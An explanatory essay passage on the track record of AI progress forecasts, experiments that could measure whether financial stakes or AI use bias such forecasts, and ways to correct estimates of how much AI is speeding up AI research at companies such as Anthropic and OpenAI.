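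The expert panel has underestimated revenue too. According to Todd, its superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Most of the panel expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may be too high.

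Revenue is a poor guide to whether AI makes its users more productive. A firm that overestimates how much time AI saves will pay for it just as readily as a firm that has measured the saving. Rapid sales growth therefore shows that people believe in AI, but part of that belief could itself be the excessive optimism called hopium. Revenue also doesn't measure profit, since a company can sell more every month and still lose money.

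The cautious forecasters have so far been right about the economy as a whole, though perhaps not about revenue. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The panel's forecasts of junior hiring at large technology companies run to 2040, and the median expert expected hiring to stay near its present low level. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

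Forecasters may predict AI capabilities better than political and cultural changes because capabilities follow smoother trends. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a much-admired forecast published in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, mostly came true, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo argues that extending a line on a graph works for test scores, but that for politics it often can't be done or gives the wrong answer.

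### How much do the misses prove?

Across the four AI results in the tournament, experts in 2022 had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, while superforecasters had assigned 9.7%. Marking down the experts' forecasts to allow for hype would have made them less accurate, whatever had caused the experts' relative optimism.

However, the four results are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four unrelated surprises would be. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, that all four would happen. After an outcome that unlikely, forecasters should conclude that their whole view of AI was wrong. But all four results depended on language models getting better at reasoning. If that one development was enough to bring about all of them, the chance of all four could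 have been as high as 2.3% (about 1 in 43), the probability of the least likely one. The superforecasters would still have missed badly, but there would be much less reason to reject their whole view of AI.

Many of the later misses probably also share a cause. Todd says that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Anyone who made that reasonable compromise would have forecast too little progress in mathematics, programming and revenue at once.

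Forecasts with distant deadlines distort the record further, because we can discover early that a forecast underestimated AI progress, but not that it overestimated it. If researchers expect AI to solve a problem in 2054 and it won't do so until 2080, we can't know they were wrong until 2054 has passed. The long-range forecasts settled so far would therefore be mostly underestimates even if the forecasters had no bias. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as a test score at the end of 2025, don't have this problem, and most of those were also too low.

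Being right doesn't show that a forecaster had good reasons. Steinhardt had published his reasoning along with his forecasts for 2023, so he could check both. His forecast for MATH was close, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, which made his forecast lower, and that the next record-holder might have less special training in mathematics than the last one, which made it higher. A shareholder who always predicted rapid progress, whatever the evidence, would also have looked well informed between 2021 and 2026, but he would have been badly wrong about the Human Brain Project.

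Forecasting well might not even have required skill. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a simple formula that answered every question by extending the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

Accuracy about the next few years is also little help in deciding whom to believe on AGI. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks. One question that closes in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor. If he doesn't, they will be 0.0001 and 0.008, and the superforecasters will have been right to be more sceptical.

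## How could the effect of use or profit on a forecast be measured?

Researchers could start by asking many people for forecasts, recording each person's stake, AI use and knowledge, and waiting to see what happens. They could then fit a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same:

*e* = *α* + *βS* + *γU* + *δK* + *ε*

- *e* is a person's average signed error, in percentage points if the forecasts are probabilities.
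- *S* is the person's stake, which could be 1 for someone whose income or savings depend on AI and 0 for everyone else. *β* is how many points higher people with a stake forecast than people without one who use AI as much and know as much about it.
- *U* is the number of hours a week the person uses AI, and *γ* is the difference that goes with one more hour.
- *K* is the person's score on a quiz about AI, counted from the average score, and *δ* is the difference that goes with one more correct answer.
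- *α* is the expected error of someone with no stake and an average quiz score who never uses AI.
- *ε* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, such as temperament.

Suppose insiders, who work for AI companies, and outsiders, who don't, forecast the same events. The insiders' average probability is 60% and the outsiders' is 40%. Insiders also use AI for 20 more hours a week and get two more quiz questions right. If the regression gives *β* = 4, *γ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 3, then 4 points of the 20-point gap are associated with the stake, 10 with use (20 × 0.5) and 6 with knowledge (2 × 3). Someone who compared only the two averages might attribute all 20 points to profit.

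### Disagreement is not error

The size of the gap doesn't show which group is wrong. That depends on how many of the events happen.

| | Insiders | Outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Signed error if 65% of the events happen | −5 | −25 | 20 points |
| Signed error if 50% happen | +10 | −10 | 20 points |
| Signed error if 35% happen | +25 | +5 | 20 points |

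The outsiders are much further off if 65% of the events happen, and the insiders are if 35% happen. The gap between the two groups is 20 points either way, because everyone answered the same questions and so has the same outcome subtracted from their forecast. For the same reason, the outcomes change *α* in the regression but not *β*, *γ* or *δ*, so a researcher could estimate *β* as soon as the forecasts came in, without waiting for the outcomes.

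A positive *β* therefore means that people with a stake expect more progress than similar people without one, but they may or may not be too optimistic. Suppose the stake caused insiders to raise their average forecast from 56% to 60%, and 65% of the events happen. The stake then made their forecast more accurate, because it was wrong by 5 points instead of 9.

Luck can also make the wrong group look right. Suppose the insiders are correct that each event has a 60% chance. With only 20 unrelated events, there is about a one-in-four chance that ten or fewer happen, and the outsiders' forecast of 40% would then look at least as good. With 100 unrelated events, the chance that half or fewer happen falls to about 3%. Adding more forecasters doesn't help, and unrelated questions about AI are hard to find because one good new model can settle many of them at once.

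A bigger difficulty is that *β* may not measure the effect of the stake at all. A quiz about published research won't measure what insiders know about unreleased models, so *β* will mix the effect of their salaries with the effects of that knowledge and of any optimism that led them to join the industry. *β* could also understate the effect of a stake. If people use AI more because they own AI shares, and using it raises their forecasts, *γ* will include part of the effect of owning the shares.

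### A motorcyclist sues a driver

Researchers can separate wishes from knowledge by giving people identical evidence and deciding at random what they stand to gain. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, using a lawsuit based on a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident.

*Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) describes the procedure. The researchers paired students, with one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same evidence and knew that a judge had read it too. Each privately predicted the judge's award and earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without agreement cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees, worth 50 cents in real money. If they never agreed, the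 judge's award of $30,560 applied.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs in a series of experiments like this one predicted an award almost twice as large as defendants did. In the paper's own experiment, which used the same case, the average gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 among 26 pairs who bargained in the ordinary way, or about 70% of what the judge awarded. The students seem to have believed their predictions, because they acted on them at a cost. Among all 49 pairs in that experiment, the gap averaged $6,562 for pairs who settled and $41,800 for those who didn't.

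Stubborn people might both predict extreme awards and refuse to settle, so the 1995 experiment also varied when students learned their roles. Some knew their roles from the start, while others read the evidence and predicted the award before learning them. Landeo reports that the two sides' predictions differed more in the first group, and that students in this group were less likely to settle and took longer when they did.

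The difference in the gap was almost guaranteed, since students who don't know which side they are on can't favour it. The difference in settlements is more interesting, because all the students had the same reasons to hold out for more money by the time they bargained. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains that the researchers expected this difference because they thought people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively. When students in the 1997 experiment first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to $4,676, so they had probably been overlooking those weaknesses.

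The effect may be smaller than the original experiments suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, ran a computerised version of the 1995 experiment. Pairs who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A statistical comparison of the two experiments favoured the conclusion that timing has no effect, though Hippel and Hoeppner still consider their replication a success. They also found that the effect on settlements came entirely from how participants weighed the legal arguments.

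### What random roles reveal

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used a similar method on a question with no known answer. In groups of three, with two as opposing lawyers and one as a judge, 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. Afterwards, 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it. Most had received their roles less than an hour earlier.

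Because chance decided the roles, the two sides should have agreed on average. Spamann points out that their disagreement reveals bias even though nobody knows the right answer, since at least one side must be wrong. Random assignment therefore solves half of the problem in the insider example, but it doesn't show which side is wrong, or whether both are. The students who played judges help somewhat, because 40% of them predicted a government win, a share between those of the two sides. But neutral people can be wrong too, as most neutral forecasters of AI have been in recent years.

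The students also said how confident they were, and the bias appeared when Spamann converted their answers into probabilities. By contrast, Krizan and Windschitl's review found that in games of chance, people's wishes affected their guesses but not their stated probabilities. Forecasting a court case, like forecasting AI, requires people to weigh arguments, so their wishes have more opportunity to influence the forecast than when they predict the draw of a card.

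But the bias may have come from building a case, as Schwardmann and colleagues suggested about their debaters, rather than from a wish. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because earlier research found that this kind of bias persists after people give up their role and no longer have a reason to favour one side. Building a case for AI could bias an AI company's head of marketing even if she owned no shares and didn't care whether AI succeeded.

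### The same experiment with AI

An AI version could use a test that an evaluator has finished but not published. Suppose an AI agent has attempted 100 accounting jobs. Participants all read the same file of earlier models' scores, examples of good and bad work, and comments from accountants. They then predict how many jobs the agent completed, with a $5 bonus for coming within five of the correct number. As with the judge's award, the answer already exists, so the researchers can calculate each person's signed error the same day.

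Each participant also receives one of three tickets at random. The first pays $1 for every job the agent completed, the second pays $1 for every job it failed, and the third pays $50 regardless. Suppose that people with the first ticket predict 62 completed jobs on average, those with the second predict 50, and those with the third predict 60. The 12-job gap between the first two groups must be due to the tickets, and most of it comes from people who wanted the agent to fail. If the true number is 70, all three groups underestimated the agent, and the people who stood to profit from its success were the closest.

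Researchers could also vary when people learn which ticket they hold. The 1995 experiment had no group that learned its roles after reading but before predicting. Adding one would help show how wishes affect forecasts. The table gives the gaps, in completed jobs, that two simple theories predict.

| When people learn which ticket they hold | If wishes affect how people read the evidence | If wishes affect only the final guess |
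|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 12 | 12 |
| After reading, before predicting | 0 | 12 |
| After predicting | 0 | 0 |

To test whether arguing for AI matters more than wanting it to succeed, researchers could ask some holders of the $50 ticket to write a sales pitch for the agent. If these holders then overestimated the agent as much as people who are paid when it succeeds, a sales job might be enough to make someone too optimistic, even without shares.

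The bonus for accuracy could lead someone whose ticket pays out when the agent succeeds to predict failure as insurance, so that he earns something either way. This would hide some of the bias. The bonus should be much smaller than the ticket to limit this, but a smaller bonus also gives people less reason to be accurate.

A ticket worth at most $100 is also a much smaller stake than a career. Researchers could instead give people $1,000 in shares that they can't sell for a year, choosing at random between AI companies and, say, supermarkets. But people who own AI shares may start to follow AI news, so the experiment would change what they know as well as what they stand to gain. Because owners may overreact to both good and bad news, as they did in Hartzmark and colleagues' experiment, the researchers would need to ask for forecasts several times during the year.

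### Giving people AI at random

Randomly assigning AI use would test whether use itself raises forecasts. *The efficiency-gain illusion* randomly assigned it, but only for two short tasks and without asking about the future of AI. Researchers could run a stronger experiment over two months by recruiting people who have only used a free chatbot, giving half of them a paid agent for their work, and then asking everyone what AI will be able to do in a year's time.

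If individual forecasts typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, the experiment needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Some people given the agent will never open it, and some in the other group will buy one. If each makes up a fifth of their group, the expected difference shrinks from five points to three, and the researchers need about 700 people per group. They can't exclude the people who ignored the agent, because those people may already have been the least enthusiastic. People who drop out cause the same problem, as METR found when programmers refused to work without AI.

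Even a clear result would have two explanations, because people who use an agent for weeks also gain evidence about what AI can do. To separate these, the researchers could pair each user with someone who reads a complete record of that user's sessions without using the agent. Both would then have the same evidence. If the users still predicted more progress than the readers, something about using AI must have made the difference, perhaps the pleasure of it or the effort they had put in. But reading someone else's records is boring, and readers who skim would miss evidence. The researchers might then mistake these readers' ignorance for a lack of bias.

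### People who change jobs

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to work at OpenAI for three years, but they can follow people who choose to work there, provided that they collect forecasts before anyone applies. Suppose people who join AI companies raise their average forecast from 40% to 60% within a year, while similar people who stay elsewhere go from 40% to 52% because both groups have seen AI improve. Joining is then associated with an additional rise of 20 − 12 = 8 percentage points.

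Comparing people with their earlier selves accounts for long-standing optimism but not recent optimism. If someone is amazed by a new model in March and joins its maker in May, as Karpathy may have done, the job will seem to have changed his mind unless researchers also questioned him in April. It would help to compare applicants who narrowly got a job offer with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have been about equally optimistic beforehand.

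New employees also gain a stake and inside knowledge at the same time, so an effect of joining could come from either. People who leave are more useful to study because they lose the salary but, for a few months, still know most of what they knew. If their forecasts become less optimistic as soon as they leave, a change in knowledge can't be the reason. But people may resign because they have lost faith in the company, and many keep their shares. Researchers would do best to study people who lost their jobs when a whole team closed, and to record who sold their shares.

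The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel provides the kind of record this design needs, but its 20 members from leading AI companies are too few. If a tenth of them left each year and were replaced, it would take 25 years to observe 50 departures.

### Public claims and private forecasts

The methods so far measure what people believe, but an AI executive may not believe her own public forecasts. To find out, researchers need to compare them with private forecasts that she has a reason to get right. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment of this kind about the sale of a company.

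In the experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about the company. Each agent gave a public valuation, which both the buyer and the seller saw, and then a private one that only the experimenter saw. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value chosen by a panel of accounting and finance professors. To examine the effect of money as well, the researchers paid some agents a flat $9 for the main task and paid others more if their client got a better price.

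Moore and colleagues found that the agents' bias persisted in private, where it should have disappeared if they had only been exaggerating for their clients. The researchers conclude that the agents believed their biased valuations. They also tested professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, using invented cases. The auditors approved a company's questionable accounts 29% of the time when they imagined that the company had hired them, and 21% when they imagined working for an outside investor.

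Even if an AI executive's public and private forecasts matched, she might have convinced herself by repeating the public one. The agents in the experiment gave their public valuations first, which could have influenced their private ones. An experimenter can reverse the order for half of the participants, but can't do that for an executive who has already given interviews for years.

The executive might also repeat her public forecast because she doesn't trust the researchers to keep her private one secret. A leak could cost her company far more than any prize for accuracy is worth. Paying for accuracy also may not remove a sincere bias. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) cites an experiment in which people playing prosecutors and defence lawyers remained biased when they could earn €100 for predicting the verdict.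 Researchers can't pay anyone this year for being right about 2040, so they would have to ask about the next few months and hope that the answers reveal something about longer forecasts.

### Welcome and unwelcome news

The last design tests whether people who want AI to advance accept news of success more readily than news of failure. To make the test fair, both kinds of news must be equally strong evidence. Researchers could ask about many AI agents, each of which has passed or failed a test. A computer would report one result to each participant, and participants would know that its reports are correct only two times out of three.

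Someone who thinks an agent is 50% likely to have passed should move up 17 points, to 67%, if the computer reports a pass, and down 17 points, to 33%, if it reports a failure. Suppose people with AI shares move up by 17 points after a pass but down by only 8 after a failure. This 9-point gap looks like wishful thinking, though their shares may not be the cause. If people with no stake move up by 17 points and down by 14, they have a gap of 3 points, so owning shares is associated with the other 6. To show that the shares caused this difference, the researchers would have to assign shares at random.

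They would also have to ask each person which result they wanted, since a shareholder who fears for her job might welcome a failure.

This method is precise because it leaves little room for interpretation. With real news about AI, people choose what to read and how far to trust it, and most of the bias may enter through those choices. A more realistic version would show participants ten headlines, five about successes and five about failures, and let them open any four before making a forecast. If people randomly given a stake in AI's success opened more of the success stories, that would show that the stake had already biased their choice of what to read. But the researchers would no longer know how much each person's forecast should have changed, because no one can say exactly how strong the evidence in a news story is.

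## How could forecasts of AI progress be corrected for it?

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on estimates of how much AI is already speeding up AI research. If better AI helps researchers build still better AI, a modest error in that estimate can move a forecast by a year or more. The people who know most about the speedup are researchers at AI companies, who use AI all day and often own shares in their employer. Using or profiting from AI could bias their impressions, and so bias forecasts that rely on them.

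### The estimate behind a forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

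Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks inside the company. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

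The 1.9 comes from test scores, not from people's impressions of their own speed, but it depends on how METR analyses those scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. The 80% is a judgement, and employees' impressions may have influenced it, since METR's sources included staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast and AI were responsible for half of the increase, AI's contribution would be 1.2x.

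Lifland and colleagues reached their dates by several routes.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7x by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
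| Extend the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The group warns that staff may overstate the speedup. But the staff reports produce the latest date in the table, so leaving them out wouldn't make the overall forecast later. The February date deserves more suspicion. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of simulated futures, and it moves later when the group also requires the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2x in May.

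### What an agent finishes by itself

OpenAI has published a measure based on the tasks its agents complete, not on how fast people feel they are working. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring the training of new models but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

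An agent's success rate is different from how much it speeds up someone's work. Suppose a researcher's tasks each take her three hours by hand. With an agent, she spends half an hour instructing it and checking its work, and if it fails she does the task herself. At a 46% success rate, a task takes her 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours on average, so she works 1.4 times as fast. At 23% she works only 1.1 times as fast, and at 79%, 2.7 times as fast. The success rate doubled between March and October, but her speedup would have risen by less than a third.

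The rate also depends on which jobs researchers give the agents. It will look high if they assign only jobs they expect the agents to manage, and it may stay flat as agents improve if researchers respond by assigning harder jobs. Someone also has to judge whether a task is finished and how long a person would have needed. OpenAI's figures are better evidence than a survey, but OpenAI produced them itself and has a stake in the result.

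### Turning 3x into 2x

METR's early 2025 trial suggests a simple correction for an engineer's claim that AI makes her three times as fast. The developers believed tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long. Tasks therefore took 1.19 / 0.80 = 1.49 times as long as the developers believed. If the engineer is wrong by the same ratio, her real speedup is 3 / 1.49, or about 2x.

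Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will be able to do all of a company's programming once it makes engineers 20 times as fast. She tracks the extra speed, which is the speedup minus one, and expects it to double every six months. A 3x speedup is an extra speed of 2, and growing from 2 to 19 takes log₂(19/2) = 3.2 doublings, or about 19 months from December 2026. If the speedup is 2x instead, the extra speed is 1, so reaching 19 takes one more doubling and her forecast date is six months later.

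But the forecaster could get very different dates from equally simple corrections.

| What she does with the reported 3x | Speedup she uses | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 3.0x | July 2028 |
| Divides it by 1.49 | 2.0x | January 2029 |
| Takes 39 percentage points off the time saved | 1.4x | September 2029 |
| Uses the ratio from the 2022 Copilot trial | 5.0x | January 2028 |

The third row uses the same trial as the second. METR's developers overestimated their time saving by 39 percentage points (they thought they had saved 20% but took 19% longer), and the trial doesn't show whether someone who reports a 3x speedup would be wrong by the same ratio or by the same number of points. In the Copilot trial, users thought they were 1.35 times as productive but finished about 2.3 times as fast, so a correction based on that trial would raise the reported speedup.

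A trial of sixteen developers using early 2025 tools can't establish which row is right. Even if the ratio is the right method, the trial's confidence interval allows a corrected speedup anywhere from 1.7x to 2.4x. The developers were also working on old, complicated projects that they knew very well, and their tools were much weaker than today's agents. Their mistake is a good reason for forecasters to allow for error in self-reports, but it doesn't establish how much to subtract.

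A forecaster who corrects today's figure also has to correct the older ones, and this can make her forecast date earlier. Suppose she chose a doubling time of six months because engineers reported 1.5x a year ago and report 3x now, so their extra speed (the amount above 1x) went from 0.5 to 2. Dividing both reports by 1.49 gives 1.01x and 2x. The extra speed then grows from less than 0.01 to about 1, which is almost seven doublings in a year. At that rate, AI would reach 20x in July 2027, a year earlier than if she had corrected nothing.

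That date is far too precise, given that it depends on whether engineers a year ago were 1% or 5% faster. But Lifland and colleagues' update contains a less extreme example. One of their methods gives December 2027 if staff reported their past speedups accurately, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speedup has come since. Correcting for exaggeration by AI users therefore doesn't necessarily make a forecast later.

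### Measuring output and asking better questions

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in output, while Kwa estimated about 2.5x from the amount of code the company merged. The ratio is 1.6, close to the 1.49 from METR's trial, so data from newer tools gives the correction some support. Kwa's calculation doesn't depend much on the choice of economic formula, since all the standard ones put the gain above 2x if a line of code is worth what it was before 2025. That assumption is the weak point, because an agent can write any amount of code. The measure will get worse as companies use more agents, and would get worse still if managers rewarded people for how much code they merged.

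Another randomised trial would avoid this problem, but METR (2026) found that many programmers now refuse to work without AI. Surveys will therefore remain the cheapest source of evidence. To improve them, METR recommends that companies ask how much more valuable a person's work has become, with value carefully defined, instead of how much faster it is. In its own survey of technical workers, the median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value.

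Changing the question lowers the answer by about as much as dividing by 1.49 does. A forecaster who did both would estimate a gain of 0.9x to 1.3x, but might be correcting for the same exaggeration twice. METR acknowledges that value is also harder to think about than time.

METR also suggests asking managers or researchers who study productivity, because they already have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money and might give less biased answers, but nobody has tested this. In METR's first trial, the economists and machine-learning specialists who only read about the work overestimated the benefit of AI by more than the people doing it. Managers who approved large AI budgets also have a reason to believe the money was well spent.

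A more demanding idea is to give survey answers real consequences. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but the question was hypothetical. METR proposes that researchers ask it again and actually take AI away from some people for a month. This would make respondents consider their answers more carefully, though the salary an employee would give up is a poor guide to the value of her work, since most of that value goes to her employer.

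Companies could at least publish how they survey their staff. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to disclose the wording of its question, how long people spent answering, and what its leaders think the true figure is. Forecasters could then tell whether "4x" meant speed, quantity or value, though disclosure wouldn't make the answers accurate.

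### Learning from building projects

The British government has a standard correction for optimism about public works. In 2002 the consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large projects and compared their costs with the original estimates. The Treasury used the results to set starting additions to cost estimates of 44% for ordinary civil engineering such as roads, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for projects to develop new equipment. An official who expects an unusual tunnel to cost £100 million should start with £166 million, then reduce the addition as the project team deals with specific risks.

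The method works whether the planners' errors came from wishful thinking, honest mistakes or deliberate lowballing. But it works only if the next project resembles the earlier ones, and forecasters of AI have no obvious set of earlier cases to use. If they use Henry Markram's brain simulation and Japan's Fifth Generation project, they should expect AI much later than its builders do. Forecasts of AI test scores since 2021 have usually been too low, so forecasters who use those as their earlier cases should adjust their predictions toward faster progress.

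Even a forecaster's own record can go out of date within months. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Correcting for that would have stretched the rest of the scenario by a third. But by November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario hadn't expected for another five months. Because these are different measures, progress could be behind the scenario on one and ahead on the other, which a single correction factor would have hidden.

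### Scores and bets

In a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, less than an hour of training in probability improved people's accuracy by 6% to 11% each year. Everyone in the tournament received scores, so the experiment didn't test whether scoring makes people more accurate. Readers can use scores to see who has done well, but people who forecast elections and wars very well can still be badly wrong about AI, as the record of AI forecasts shows.

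Bets give people a reason to say what they believe. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues reported that when they asked Americans factual questions about politics, such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president, paying for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. Many people had apparently given answers that favored their party while knowing, or suspecting, that the facts were less flattering. Bets on AI progress could likewise reveal when people express more optimism than they hold.

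Paying people for accuracy does much less to correct a bias they sincerely hold. The football fans and student debaters described earlier stayed biased when they could earn money for being accurate.

Bets also work badly over the long periods that matter most for AGI. Suppose two people each put $1,000 into a pot until 2040, with the winner taking $2,000. Either could instead have saved the money at 5% interest and ended up with almost $1,900, so a person has to be about 94% sure of winning before the bet has a higher expected return than saving. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone has no use for winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in advance, which Yudkowsky must repay as $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. But that is also a loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation, which a person could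 accept without expecting the world to end.

### Listing one's own weak points

Listing the weaknesses in one's own case is one of the few remedies with strong experimental support, and one of the easiest. In a 1997 bargaining experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, the gap between the two sides' predictions shrank by more than three-quarters when students did this first. These pairs also settled more often, with 96% reaching a settlement, compared with 65% of pairs who bargained in the ordinary way.

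Gentler methods did not reduce the bias. Students who were simply told about self-serving bias made predictions as biased as before, but became more likely to expect bias in their opponent. This suggests that reading about the hopium effect will mostly make people more likely to suspect it in others. Writing an essay in favour of the other side didn't help either.

An AI forecaster could list the reasons her date may be wrong before she publishes it. She should include reasons it may be too late as well as too early, because looking only for reasons to doubt AI progress could replace one bias with another. The exercise can't give her facts she doesn't have. It brought the students closer to agreement, but that doesn't show that their judgments became more accurate.

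In structured disagreement, other people look for the weaknesses in a forecast. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which narrowed the ratio between them from 250 to about 170.

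The method failed to make people agree, but it was more useful for finding out why they disagreed, because each group learned which future events would change the other's mind. The researchers found no question with an answer due by 2030 that would close much of the gap between the groups. The method should work better for disputes about how fast AI is improving, since both sides can name a test that will be settled within a year and for which they predict different results.

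### When disclosure backfires

Readers might not be able to correct for forecasters' shares and salaries even if these were disclosed, because disclosure can change the advice itself. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people guessed the value of the coins in a jar they had seen briefly from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when they kept their incentive secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it.

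The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected a discount, or because they felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. Later experiments were more encouraging when advisers could avoid the conflict, since many avoided it rather than disclose it.

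Like the guessers, a reader who learns that a forecaster owns $2 million of AI shares can't tell how large a correction to make. She knows which way the shares might push his forecast, but not whether to add a month or ten years to his date. Disclosure can't correct the forecast, but it is still worthwhile because it lets researchers compare people with and without a stake.

### What a discount throws away

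Discounting insiders' claims would have made some recent estimates worse. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader who lowered Anthropic's public estimate, assuming that a company with a stake must be exaggerating, would have moved further from METR's figure.

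Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI), was surprised that so many people were surprised. Insiders had been saying loudly that they saw signs of fast progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Someone who saw only public models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once without a lasting change of pace. That argument became untenable only with data on unreleased models.

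Employees' own estimates may also be more accurate than their reputation suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if AI doubles the overall pace by improving only the algorithms, the algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the effective amount of researchers' work must be four to nine times as large, the square of that figure. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, which is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report.

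The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra says that much higher or lower figures are also plausible. Dividing the staff's 12x by 1.49 gives 8x, which would fit almost as well. Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting number. If AI were making algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast, the first part of the calculation would require only twice as much work, and 12x would be far too high.

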